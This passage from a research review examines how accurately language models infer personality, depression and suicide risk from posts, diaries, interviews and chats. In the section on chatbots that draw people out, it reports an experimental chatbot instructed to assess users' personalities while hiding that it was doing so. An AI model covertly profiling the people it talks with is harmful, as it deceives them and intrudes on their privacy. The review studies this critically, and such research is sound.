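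Another problem with using alpha here is that low values are almost inevitable when two items have to cover a very broad trait, as the questionnaire's lead author explains in *A Note on Alpha Reliability and Factor Structure in the TIPI*. An extraversion scale built from "talkative, verbal" and "untalkative, quiet" would have had a high alpha, but it would have measured only talkativeness. The note recommends instead giving people the questionnaire twice and correlating the two sets of scores.

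When people took the revised Italian version twice, their agreeableness scores correlated at 0.81. Using 0.81 as the reliability gives a corrected correlation for agreeableness of 0.14 / √0.81, or 0.16, which is much closer to the raw value. The same method puts all five traits between 0.15 and 0.25. Researchers disagree about which reliability figure suits a two-item scale (Eisinga, te Grotenhuis and Pelzer, 2012), and the choice affects the corrected correlations a good deal here, though not the raw ones.

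### Ranking people well and scoring them badly

A correlation doesn't depend on the average level of the scores. If a model rates everyone exactly two points too low, the correlation is still 1, even though every score is wrong.

Both models in the Italian study rated people much lower on agreeableness and conscientiousness than people rated themselves, and somewhat higher on extraversion. The models' average ratings for neuroticism and openness were close to the self-reports. Peters and Matz had also found that ratings of agreeableness and conscientiousness were too low, but both models in their study rated neuroticism too high.

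Two results from Piastra and Catellani show how much accuracy in ranking people on a trait can differ from accuracy in estimating their level of it. In the table, "numerical accuracy" is 1 minus the root mean square error (the typical error), on a scale one unit long.

| | Neuroticism, student essays | Openness, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-report | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Average GPT-4o score | 0.38 | 0.38 |
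| Numerical accuracy | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Correlation with self-report | 0.28 | −0.04 |

GPT-4o rated the students as far more neurotic than they rated themselves, but it ranked them by neuroticism as accurately as by any other trait. On Twitter, most people rated themselves high in openness and the model rated most of them high too, so the scores were close even though the model could not tell who was more open than whom. A study that reported only how close the scores were would make the useless openness scores look better than the useful neuroticism scores.

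About four fifths of the squared error for the students' neuroticism came from the difference in averages. Subtracting 0.39 from every score would remove that difference without changing the ranking. The typical error would then be about 0.20, roughly the same as if every student were given the group's average score. With a correlation of 0.28, even properly adjusted scores are a poor guide to an individual's neuroticism.

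Marengo and colleagues compared the models' errors with those of random guesses between 1 and 7. For conscientiousness, the models were off by 2.01 points on average and the random guesses by 2.05. The models did much better than random guessing on the other traits, but random guessing is very easy to improve on. A better test is to compare the models with always answering 4, the middle of the scale. The published figures are enough to calculate this, because the average squared error of random guesses equals that of always answering 4 plus the variance of the guesses. If the guesses were spread evenly from 1 to 7, with fractions allowed, their variance is 3. Random guessing had a squared error of 6.26 for conscientiousness, so always answering 4 would have had about 3.26, compared with the models' 5.22. It would also have had a lower error than the best extraversion scores (2.61 against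 3.09) and roughly the same error as the models on neuroticism. The models would have done better on openness and, narrowly, on agreeableness. If the guesses were whole numbers, their variance is 4, and always answering 4 has a lower error than the models on all five traits.

Some of the difference in level may not be due to model error. People may overrate their own agreeableness and conscientiousness. The scales also had different labels, as Marengo and colleagues note. The questionnaire ran from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", while the models chose between "very low" and "very high", and someone can agree strongly that they are dependable without being unusually dependable.

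A researcher who has questionnaires from some of the writers can measure the difference between their scores and the model's and subtract it, but the adjustment may not work elsewhere. For example, GPT-4o overestimated neuroticism by 0.39 on the essays and by 0.22 on the tweets. In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2024) had 155 Czech people write four letters each, including a job application and an apology, and found that GPT-3.5 showed a "positivity bias" on all five traits. This is nearly the opposite of the low agreeableness and conscientiousness scores on Facebook, perhaps because people present themselves favourably in such letters. If an organisation set a fixed cut-off, such as a conscientiousness score of at least 4, the number of people who passed could change with the model or the kind of text, even if everyone's ranking stayed the same.

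## Personality guessed from diaries, spoken thoughts and interviews

People choose what to show on Facebook, and much of what they post reveals little about them. Their personality might be easier to judge when they talk for a few minutes about their day or whatever is on their mind. Two groups of American researchers have tested language models on recorded speech of this kind and got very different results.

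Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, used seven commercial models to score personality from what participants said. Some participants spoke their thoughts aloud as they came, and others kept video diaries. The models' scores agreed closely with the participants' self-reports. The diarists talked about the day's events for one minute a day for about two weeks, according to *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, a later study that scored psychological problems from the same diaries.

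In the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, seven language models with no training for the task answered personality questions as they judged each speaker would. Their scores matched self-reports as well as or better than several established benchmarks, including ratings by people who know the person well (roughly 0.40 to 0.60) and Facebook models trained for the purpose (0.38). The average of all seven models' scores agreed with self-reports best. The scores also predicted people's emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had a mental health diagnosis or had sought treatment.

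The University of Michigan begins that announcement by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but acknowledges further down that the study did not test the models against the judgments of friends or family. The benchmark for friends comes from separate research on different people. The two samples together had a little over 160 participants. If they were about equal in size, a correlation of 0.45 in either one could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.61. That range is too wide to rank the models above or below a good friend.

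### Weak agreement in 518 interviews

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, had a much larger sample, drawn from interviews in five earlier studies of how people cope with stress. The speakers were firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people who had been through an injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. In a typical interview, the speaker listed everything they had done the day before, then talked about a difficulty in their life, how they were coping with it, and one bad and one good recent event. The interviews averaged 2,955 words. In the same session, 518 of the speakers completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire.

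In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) prompted four models to score each interview. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 mini on conscientiousness. The abstract gives a maximum of 0.27, but the researchers explained in an earlier version that this figure is for a single questionnaire item, "tends to be lazy". On extraversion, neuroticism and openness, no model's correlation was above 0.07, and many were slightly negative.

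As with the Italian Facebook posts, the scores were consistent but not accurate. When GPT-4.1 mini scored 50 of the interviews three times, agreement between runs was 0.81 or higher for every trait. Scores from different models also agreed fairly well (0.54 to 0.76). Prompting the models to reason step by step reduced agreement between models to between 0.11 and 0.34 and did not bring the scores closer to the self-reports.

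In one example from *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), a student described a week of sorority recruitment, full of dinners, dancing and new friends. GPT-5 mini rated her extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but she had rated herself at 2.0. Even a shy student has to spend that week at parties if she wants to join a sorority, and the model's written explanation included a warning that recruitment week strongly affects how people behave. Zhu and colleagues think the models often mistake a passing state for a lasting trait in this way.

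### Possible reasons for the gap

The amount of speech explains little of the difference between the diary and interview results. Fourteen one-minute diary entries contain about as much talk as one interview of around 15 minutes. When Zhu and colleagues used only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With the first 1,000 words, the highest was 0.22, and using the whole interview gave no clear improvement.

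Timing may matter more. A diary covers two weeks, so one unusual day has little effect on the overall impression, while an interview covers a single sitting. But the models also did well on the streams of thought, so timing cannot be the whole explanation if people recorded those in one session.

Before the 2025 tests, the researchers removed punctuation and very common English words, which may have weakened the results. Standard lists of such words include "I", "not" and "very", so "I am not very nervous" could be reduced to "nervous". But in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, the same group gave GPT-5 mini the interviews in conversational form, with the interviewers' questions left in, and its best correlation was only 0.16.

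Averaging over several models helped Wright's group, but it could not have rescued the interview scores. If k models each correlate with self-report at r, and with one another at a, their average correlates with self-report at

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × a))

The four models' correlations for conscientiousness averaged 0.21, and agreement between models on that trait was 0.74. Averaging seven such models would raise the correlation only to about 0.23, because they mostly make the same mistakes.

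A ten-item questionnaire is a crude measure because it has only two items per trait. Its reliability (Cronbach's alpha) ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Correcting for this unreliability raises the best correlation from 0.25 to 0.30 but barely changes correlations near zero.

The remaining explanation is that the interviewers steered everyone toward the same kinds of events. A firefighter's account of a house fire may reveal more about the job than about the speaker's personality. Diarists choose what to mention, and that choice may reveal something about them. This explanation is the most plausible, but the two projects also differed in their participants and models, so comparing them cannot show whether it is correct.

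### Chatbots that draw people out

*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) tested the effect of the conversation by randomly assigning 566 Americans to one of three versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each person exchanged 15 messages with the chatbot. One version was instructed to work out the user's Big Five traits without revealing that it was doing so, another to get to know the user, and the third only to be a helpful assistant. Afterwards, all participants filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire, and GPT-4 scored the transcripts.

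| Chatbot's instructions | Average correlation with self-report | Range across traits |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the user's personality | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.64 |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.21 |

At a correlation of 0.44, the model's scores and the questionnaire scores rank two people in the same order about 65 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent at a correlation of 0.12. The same model scored all the conversations, and the researchers randomly assigned users to chatbots, so the difference must come from the conversations. Results were similar whether the researchers told users to have a natural conversation or to use the chatbot however they liked.

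The probing chatbot's instructions included the line "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them". Users found it as natural and pleasant as the chatbot that was only getting to know them. This is good news for anyone designing a replacement for questionnaires, but it also means that people may not notice when a chatbot is profiling them.

Peters and colleagues also compared accuracy across groups defined by age, gender, race, education and income. The correlations differed significantly only between income groups, and only for conscientiousness and agreeableness. They call this analysis preliminary because the sample was so small that they had to reduce characteristics such as age and income to two groups each.

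Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, planned the conversation in more detail. They wrote 20 questions, four for each trait, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hold a short chat about each one. One extraversion question was whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A separate model read all 20 chats and scored the person. The scores correlated with a 50-item questionnaire at 0.38 for agreeableness, 0.58 for extraversion and between 0.42 and 0.46 for the other traits.

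These correlations are uncertain because the researchers hoped for 100 participants and got 33. With that sample, the 0.38 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64. The researchers also call the chat and questionnaire scores "statistically equivalent" for three traits because the averages did not differ significantly, but a real difference could easily go undetected with 33 people. Even identical averages would not show that the two methods gave the same person the same score.

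When a chatbot gets people to talk about themselves, its scores also become more like self-reports. As in the well-being study by Kjell and colleagues, people answer nearly the same question twice, so any flattering view they have of themselves will affect both answers. The higher correlations therefore show that a conversation can partly replace a questionnaire, but they are weaker evidence that a model can infer something the person did not describe.

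In *Asking the right questions?*, Brockbank, Dee and colleagues (2026) paired strangers for ten-minute online chats, then had each predict the other's answers to a personality inventory. Free conversation improved the predictions, but whether the questions they discussed were informative or uninformative made little difference. The researchers suggest that the value of a deep question depends on what the other person discloses in response. The probing chatbot may have had an advantage because it could choose its next question based on the last answer.

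### What a fine-tuned model may have learned

Researchers cannot improve the questions in existing interviews, but they can train a model on the transcripts. In their October 2026 study, the Kent State researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on about 414 of the 518 interviews, paired with questionnaire scores, and tested it on the other 104. They trained it twice with identical settings. They also tried Kjell and colleagues' simpler method, which fits an equation to the numbers that a language model (here called an embedding model) produces from each transcript. The table gives the correlations with self-report from *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*.

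| Trait | GPT-5 mini, prompted only | Best embedding model and equation | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Openness | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.14 |

The test included 104 people, so the true value behind the 0.72 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.80. Chance alone therefore cannot explain the advantage over prompting. For extraversion, however, the result depended heavily on the training run. The two versions differed only in the random part of training, but one did as well as the trained Facebook models and the other was not reliably better than chance.

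A more serious concern is that the model may have learned to recognise which group a speaker belongs to. The interviews came from five studies with different questions, and a transcript about night calls and burning houses is obviously a firefighter's. If firefighters rate themselves as more conscientious than students do, a model can score well by giving every firefighter a high number and every student a low one, without learning which firefighters are more conscientious than others.

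A model that predicted conscientiousness only from which study each person came from could reach a correlation equal to the square root of the share of variance that lies between studies. Reaching 0.72 this way would require about half the variance to lie between the five studies (0.72² = 0.52). Ordinary differences between occupations are unlikely to be that large.

But the questionnaire scores in this sample are strange. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.74 for conscientiousness and 2.63 for agreeableness, while most people rate themselves well above the midpoint on both. Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, studied about 1,400 older adults in St. Louis, whose averages on a 240-item questionnaire convert to about 3.7 and 3.8 on the same scale. The conscientiousness scores in the pooled interviews also varied widely,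 with a standard deviation of 1.30. If the standard deviation within each study were 0.9, differences between the studies would account for half the variance, and knowing which study a person was in would be enough to reach 0.72. Differences that large might mean that the five studies recorded or scored the answers differently. This is speculation, but it would also explain why the prompted models' ratings of these two traits were so far above the self-reports.

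The effect of training size fits this explanation. With a smaller embedding model, the equation predicted conscientiousness better when the researchers trained it on 82 people (0.58) than on all 414 (0.48). Learning subtle signs of personality usually takes data from thousands of people, but 82 are enough to learn to tell a firefighter from a student. The researchers suggest another possible reason, which is that they did not tune the equation for each sample size.

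Some evidence points the other way. A fine-tuned version of Llama 2 could barely predict conscientiousness, though it should also have been able to recognize a firefighter. Either its training failed or the signal is not so simple. Calculating the correlations separately within each of the five studies, or training on four studies and testing on the fifth, could help settle this. The published correlations are all for the pooled sample.

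Analyses of the same interviews have also produced different results. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, used the smaller embedding model with the same kind of equation and got 0.07 for conscientiousness, compared with 0.48 in the October paper. Choosing different people for the test would rarely produce such a large difference, so something in the preparation of the data or the text probably changed, but it is not clear what.

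The St. Louis interviews are a better test of fine-tuning, because everyone came from one study and had the same task, which was to tell the story of their life since age 18 in four chapters. *Language-Based AI Modeling of Personality Traits and Pathology from Life Narrative Interviews* reports that a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model than GPT-4.1 mini, predicted scores on the long questionnaire at above 0.40 for people it had not been trained on.

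Hussain and colleagues got much higher figures from the same interviews. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on short passages, then trained a second network to combine the passages in order. Their method explained 30 to 52 percent of the variance, depending on the trait, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.55 to 0.72. They tested it on every part of the sample in turn, so a lucky split cannot explain the result. But RoBERTa explained only 2 to 19 percent without the second network, and 10 to 20 percent with a different standard network in its place. Because the result depends so much on one component, another group needs to replicate it. Until then, a correlation of about 0.4 is a safer estimate of what fine-tuning can achieve with an interview.

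### When the self-report may be wrong

All these correlations are measured against people's own answers. Matšenas and colleagues call validation "inherently circular" because nobody can observe true personality directly. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* concludes more narrowly that the model's scores are predictions of how people describe themselves and should not be read as direct measurements of personality.

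When a model's scores differ from a questionnaire's, a third measure can help show how much of the difference is the model's error. In the Facebook data from Park and colleagues, the third measure is friends' ratings. Self-ratings from the questionnaire correlated at 0.32 with friends' ratings and at 0.39 with the trained language model's scores. If the language scores contained only information already in the self-ratings, they should have correlated with friends' ratings at about 0.39 × 0.32, or 0.12. The actual correlation was 0.24, so the language scores and friends' ratings share some information that the self-ratings lack.

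The same three correlations give a rough estimate of how well each measure tracks the trait itself, on the assumption that the measures have nothing else in common. For the language model, the estimate is

√(0.39 × 0.24 / 0.32) = 0.54

The corresponding figures are 0.72 for the questionnaire and 0.44 for the friends, who had answered only two questions per trait. By these estimates, the questionnaire is still the best of the three measures, but the model is considerably better than its 0.39 suggests.

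The assumption is doubtful, though, because Facebook friends see many of the same posts as the model and may share its stereotypes, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. A fairer test would use ratings from people who know the speaker well but have not seen or heard the text.

The St. Louis study comes closer to this. It collected personality ratings from people who knew the participants, and *Language-Based AI Modeling of Personality Traits and Pathology from Life Narrative Interviews* reports that these ratings supported the language scores for the Big Five. These acquaintances are unlikely to have heard the recorded interviews, though they may know many of the same stories. They have also seen years of the participants' behaviour. They can probably judge better than the participants themselves whether a participant interrupts or arrives late, but they know less about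 what a participant worries about. Their ratings are therefore a stronger criterion for agreeableness and conscientiousness than for neuroticism.

Ratings by strangers who read the same text are less useful for checking whether a model's judgments are accurate. In a study described in Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, ten people and six chatbots judged the personalities of 70 people from their written self-descriptions. The chatbots tended to rate some traits, including openness and self-esteem, higher than the human readers did. Both groups had only the text to go on, so comparing their ratings can't show which group was right.

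Records of behaviour don't depend on anyone's opinion of the person. A phone could log how many conversations someone has in a month, and a calendar could show how often they miss appointments. One day's behaviour depends mostly on circumstances, as the student's recruitment week shows, so a useful record has to cover many days. It also has to be separate from the text the model reads. The scores from Wright and colleagues predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which is evidence that a questionnaire alone cannot provide. But if a diarist mentions dinner with friends or an appointment with a therapist, a model may use that to score extraversion or neuroticism. The score will then "predict" socialising or treatment partly because the diary already mentioned it. Predicting behaviour in a later month, from diaries that do not mention it, would be stronger evidence.

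The limits of self-report don't explain the prompted models' poor scores from the pooled interviews. For extraversion, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings correlated with self-ratings at only 0.04. If self-ratings correlate with the trait itself at 0.72, the model's correlation with the trait is probably still only about 0.06. Unless something is wrong with the questionnaire data themselves, the model judged the trait poorly.

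## Depression and suicide risk

Depression should be easier to infer from text than personality, because people often mention its symptoms. Someone who writes that they have slept badly for a month and enjoy nothing has described two of them. Researchers can also check the inferences against a widely used measure, the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8). People report how often they have had each of eight symptoms in the past two weeks, and their answers are added up to a total between 0 and 24. A total of 10 or more usually counts as depression. The longer PHQ-9 adds a question about thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

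How well a model detects depression or suicide risk depends a good deal on why the person was speaking or writing. Researchers have tested models on answers to questions about symptoms, on accounts of an ordinary day, and on posts or messages that people wrote for their own reasons.

### How much the text says about mood

*Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 50 studies. It included only studies with an independent measure of depression, such as a questionnaire or diagnosis, and excluded those that relied on social media alone. On average, the models classified 80 percent of cases correctly.

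That figure overstates the performance of models tested on mostly healthy people. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of depressed people and the share of healthy people whom the model classifies correctly, so a model that labels everyone healthy scores only 50 percent. In the 16 studies with enough data to calculate it, balanced accuracy averaged 71 percent.

| Source of the text | Studies | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
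|---|---|---|---|
| Structured clinical interviews | 18 | 84% | 81–88% |
| Messages and other communication | 5 | 79% | 66–88% |
| Answers to open-ended questions | 18 | 75% | 68–81% |
| Conversations with a therapist | 2 | 70% | 50–84% |

Models did best on clinical interviews, probably because the interviewer asks about mood directly. The ranking of the other text sources is unclear because few studies covered messages or therapy. The source of the text explained about 14 percent of the variation between studies, and no other characteristic that Fisher and colleagues tested, including the type of model, explained a significant amount. They used the best model from each study, which makes all the averages somewhat too high.

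The contrast is sharper between individual studies. In one listed by Fisher and colleagues, de Hond and colleagues (2024) used a model to look for depression in emails that 4,070 cancer patients had sent to their care teams. The model was right 92.5 percent of the time, but only 127 of the patients had a depression diagnosis, so labelling nobody as depressed would have been right 96.9 percent of the time. It found 13 percent of the depressed patients, and its AUC was 0.54, barely above chance. Patients presumably write to a cancer team more about appointments and side effects than about their mood. By contrast, Gu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to score people's descriptions of their symptoms in their own words, and its scores correlated with self-reports at 0.83.

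Some of the variation comes from the measure of depression that models are tested against. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) excluded studies that had inferred depression from keywords or from users' own declarations online. The remaining 15 models had a pooled correlation of 0.605. Zhang and colleagues did not compute this from two sets of scores but converted it from each model's sensitivity (also called recall, here the share of depressed people whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of other people whom it leaves unflagged). By the usual formula, 0.605 corresponds to about 80 percent on both. Models did better against clinicians' diagnoses (about 85 percent) than against questionnaires (about 74 percent). Clinicians' judgments may be the better criterion, or the diagnosed patients may have been more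 obviously ill.

Prompted language models have produced some higher figures. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reports sensitivities of 84 to 93 percent and specificities of 80 to 96 percent for depression and anxiety, but these come from a few small, very different studies. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* pooled studies of GPT-4 that also covered suicidality and post-traumatic stress, and found an average sensitivity of 83 percent, with a confidence interval from 38 to 97 percent.

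### Errors in questionnaire points

More than half of the studies that Fisher and colleagues reviewed used the same collection of interviews or its extension. Each participant in the original 189 interviews talked with an animated character controlled by a person, and also filled in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) used these interviews to predict each participant's score.

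Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 23 questions about each transcript on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight questions covered how strongly the person expressed each PHQ-8 symptom, five covered tone and wording, and ten covered distorted thinking, such as treating one setback as proof of failure. They then used an equation fitted on 140 people to turn the answers into a predicted score. The table gives the average error for 46 people left out of the fitting.

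| What they asked the model about | Average error, PHQ-8 points |
|---|---|
| All 23 questions | 2.91 |
| Symptoms only | 2.97 |
| Tone and wording only | 3.40 |
| Distorted thinking only | 3.60 |
| The depression score itself, in one step | 3.51 |
| Matters unrelated to depression | 5.12 |

The error with the unrelated questions is roughly the error to expect when the model has little useful information. Using all 23 questions cut that error by about two fifths. The symptom questions alone did nearly as well, so the model seems mainly to have recovered what people said about their symptoms. On 86 further interviews, which a computer conducted without human control, the average error was 2.86 with all the questions and 3.87 when the model gave a score in one step.

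A three-point error is small enough for comparing the averages of large groups, but it can change one person's result because the usual severity bands are only five points wide. Someone whose questionnaire score is 11 could get an 8 from the model and fall below the cut-off. Xian, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment*, similarly found that models detected depression well in clinical interviews but agreed poorly with a human rater on its severity, especially when it was mild.

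Individual symptoms are even harder to judge. In *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening*, Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 of the same interviews and asked them to judge each PHQ-8 item, without showing them any scored examples. On average, GPT-4o correctly judged whether a symptom was present 76 percent of the time. But most people do not have most of the symptoms, so a model can often be right just by answering that a symptom is absent. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored only 0.25.

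*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test, using about 2,000 telephone calls to a health insurer in which a case manager had asked the PHQ questions aloud. Annotators cut that part out, and a model estimated each caller's PHQ score from the words and the sound of the caller's voice in the rest. On 671 held-out calls, the average error was 4.06 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, giving every caller the average score would have been off by about 4.8 points on average. The model ranked people better than this suggests, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 depending on the cut-off.

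Some of Karlin's co-authors work for the company that makes the model. The model read the case manager's side of the conversation as well as the client's. A case manager who has just heard someone's answers may express concern or offer a referral, and cutting out the questionnaire would not remove those clues.

### Two weeks of one-minute diaries

*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) used the diaries from which Wright and colleagues had scored personality. The 108 participants were American adults aged 18 to 40, about half of whom had received mental health treatment. Each day, they described the most significant event, who was there, and how they behaved and felt. They were not asked about symptoms. Each participant recorded about 15 entries, typically 120 words long.

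Six commercial models rated every entry from 0 to 100 on five domains: negative affectivity (anxiety and low mood), detachment (withdrawal from other people), disinhibition (acting on impulse), antagonism (including hostility and callousness), and anankastia (rigid perfectionism and self-restraint). The researchers averaged the ratings. Every evening, participants also rated themselves on 81 statements about the past 24 hours, such as "I worried about being abandoned".

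Ringwald and colleagues found in these data that people with higher average scores from the models also reported more problems on average. This between-person correlation averaged 0.42 across the five domains and was highest for negative affectivity (0.61). A person's score also tended to rise on days when that person reported more problems than usual, but this within-person correlation averaged only 0.28. At these averages, the models would put two people in the same order as their self-reports about 64 percent of the time, and two days of one person's life about 59 percent of the time. The accuracy for days is too low for a therapist to judge from the scores whether a patient's Tuesday was worse than Monday, though the scores could reveal a pattern across many patients and days.

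The researchers note that 0.42 is close to the agreement found in earlier research between people's self-reports and the judgments of relatives, friends or clinicians (0.43 to 0.45). As with the personality scores from these diaries, this compares different groups of people. The models also had an advantage because participants described and rated the same day, so one bad evening would affect both the diary entry and the rating.

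Ringwald and colleagues tested discriminant validity by checking whether each model score correlated most strongly with the matching self-report. It did for all five domains, both between and within persons. If the models had detected only general unhappiness, their detachment scores should have correlated with self-reported anxiety at least as strongly as with self-reported detachment.

The scores agreed less well with measures taken at the start of the study. Agreement with a questionnaire averaged 0.28, and several scores correlated more strongly with the wrong domain than with their own. Participants' daily self-reports had the same problem, so the models are not its only cause. Clinical psychology trainees had also interviewed every participant, and the models' scores correlated with the matching interview ratings at 0.54 for negative affectivity, 0.32 for disinhibition and 0.28 for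 detachment, but at less than 0.15 for antagonism and anankastia.

Those two domains did worse in another test, which compared how the model scores and the self-reports related to 48 other measures. People whom the models scored high on antagonism were more agreeable, less narcissistic and less impulsive than people who reported high antagonism themselves. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people seldom volunteer their worst behaviour when they talk about their day but will admit to it on a questionnaire. A better model could not recover behaviour that the speaker left out.

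### Depression or general distress

The interviews also give some reason to think that the scores partly reflect general distress. The models' disinhibition scores correlated at 0.32 with interviewers' ratings of disinhibition but at 0.50 with their ratings of negative affectivity. Antagonism scores correlated with interview-rated negative affectivity (0.36) but hardly with interview-rated antagonism. Scores for anankastia (perfectionism) correlated with symptoms of depression and anxiety (0.30) but not with interview-rated anankastia. Ringwald and colleagues take this last result as evidence of clinical validity, since the participants' own anankastia ratings were related to nothing in the interviews. But the models' anankastia scores fail the test that Campbell and Fiske proposed, because they correlated with symptoms of other conditions and not with the trait they were meant to measure.

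Facebook posts show a similar overlap. *Head versus heart* found 31 categories of words that lonely people used more or less often than others, and 27 of them were also related to depression. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive* leaves open whether a gloomy tone in people's stories about bad events comes from depression, anxiety or a generally neurotic temperament.

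Most studies cannot show whether a model detects depression or just general distress, because they compare depressed people with healthy ones, and any sign of distress will separate those groups. A better test is to compare people with different disorders. The review by Fisher and colleagues includes two such studies, both small. Tao and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to distinguish 64 patients with depression from 75 with anxiety, using their chats about daily activities. It was right 68 percent of the time, while always answering "anxiety" would have been right 54 percent of the time. The model that Oh and colleagues (2024) tested on Korean clinical interviews identified 96 percent of the depressed patients, but it also labelled three quarters of the patients with other psychiatric illnesses as depressed.

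Confusing depression with anxiety or loneliness hardly matters when deciding whom to ask "How have you been lately?", since an anxious or lonely person may welcome the question too. It matters much more when choosing a treatment or testing whether a drug relieves depression in particular.

### Black and White Facebook users

A model can detect distress in some groups and miss it in others. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) studied 868 American Facebook users who filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their status updates. Half were Black and half were White, matched on age and gender.

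Earlier research had repeatedly found that depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often, which psychologists interpreted as a sign of self-absorption. Rai and colleagues found this pattern only among White users. Black users wrote "I" more often overall, but those who were depressed used it no more than those who were not. Words about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging were also associated with depression only among White users.

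The researchers then trained one model on posts by White users and another on a similar amount of text by Black users. The table gives the correlations between predicted and self-reported depression.

| Trained on posts by | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 0.39 for White users and 0.13 for Black users, because each group had over 400 people. The model trained on Black users' posts did no better on Black users than the other model, so the usual explanation, that models are trained on too little writing by Black people, can't account for the whole gap. At 0.13, the model ranks Black users little better than chance, so a screening programme based on it would miss many who are depressed and send help mostly to White users.

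Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they did not examine, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that a more likely cause is that Facebook posts are public, and people who face prejudice have more reason to keep mental illness out of them. De Freitas expected private conversations to reveal more, and newer language models to interpret them better. The questionnaire may also work differently in the two groups. Rai and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no other measure of depression.

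*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) later found the opposite pattern in interviews. Junias and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the interviews with the animated character and one labelled example. The model's balanced accuracy was 84 percent for African American participants, 69 percent for Hispanic participants and 66 percent for White participants. This fits De Freitas's argument, but only nine African American and three Hispanic participants were depressed, so one more missed case would cut the model's sensitivity by 11 percentage points in the first group and 33 in the second. They also changed both the kind of text and the model, so their result cannot show which change made the difference.

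The evidence on gender is stronger. When the model labelled a woman as depressed, it was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for men. Depression was more common among the women in the sample, which would produce some of this gap even if the model judged both equally well. But the model's balanced accuracy was also higher for women (79 percent, compared with 69 percent for men).

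Other studies have not settled whether the models are biased between groups. The diary study could not test for this. The insurer's model did about equally well across ages, sexes and levels of social disadvantage, but the records supplied with the calls did not include race.

### Recognising suicidal thoughts

*Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* reports that about 1.7 million people in the United States attempted suicide in 2022 and 49,000 died by suicide. Many more people think about suicide than attempt it. These thoughts come and go within a day, and can lead to an attempt within minutes. Recognising that a message expresses suicidal thoughts is therefore a different task from predicting whether its writer will make an attempt. The message may contain the evidence needed to recognise suicidal thoughts, but a future attempt may depend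 on things the writer does not yet know.

Models often score highly in published tests of recognising suicide risk. *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation* reviewed 25 studies and found strong results for recent models. In one study covered by Morales Gil and colleagues, a model's risk ratings correlated with those of expert clinicians at 0.96. But many tests use social media posts that annotators labelled by reading them, or short invented cases that spell out the risk factors. Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* that general-purpose models can fail to recognise suicidal thoughts in everyday writing.

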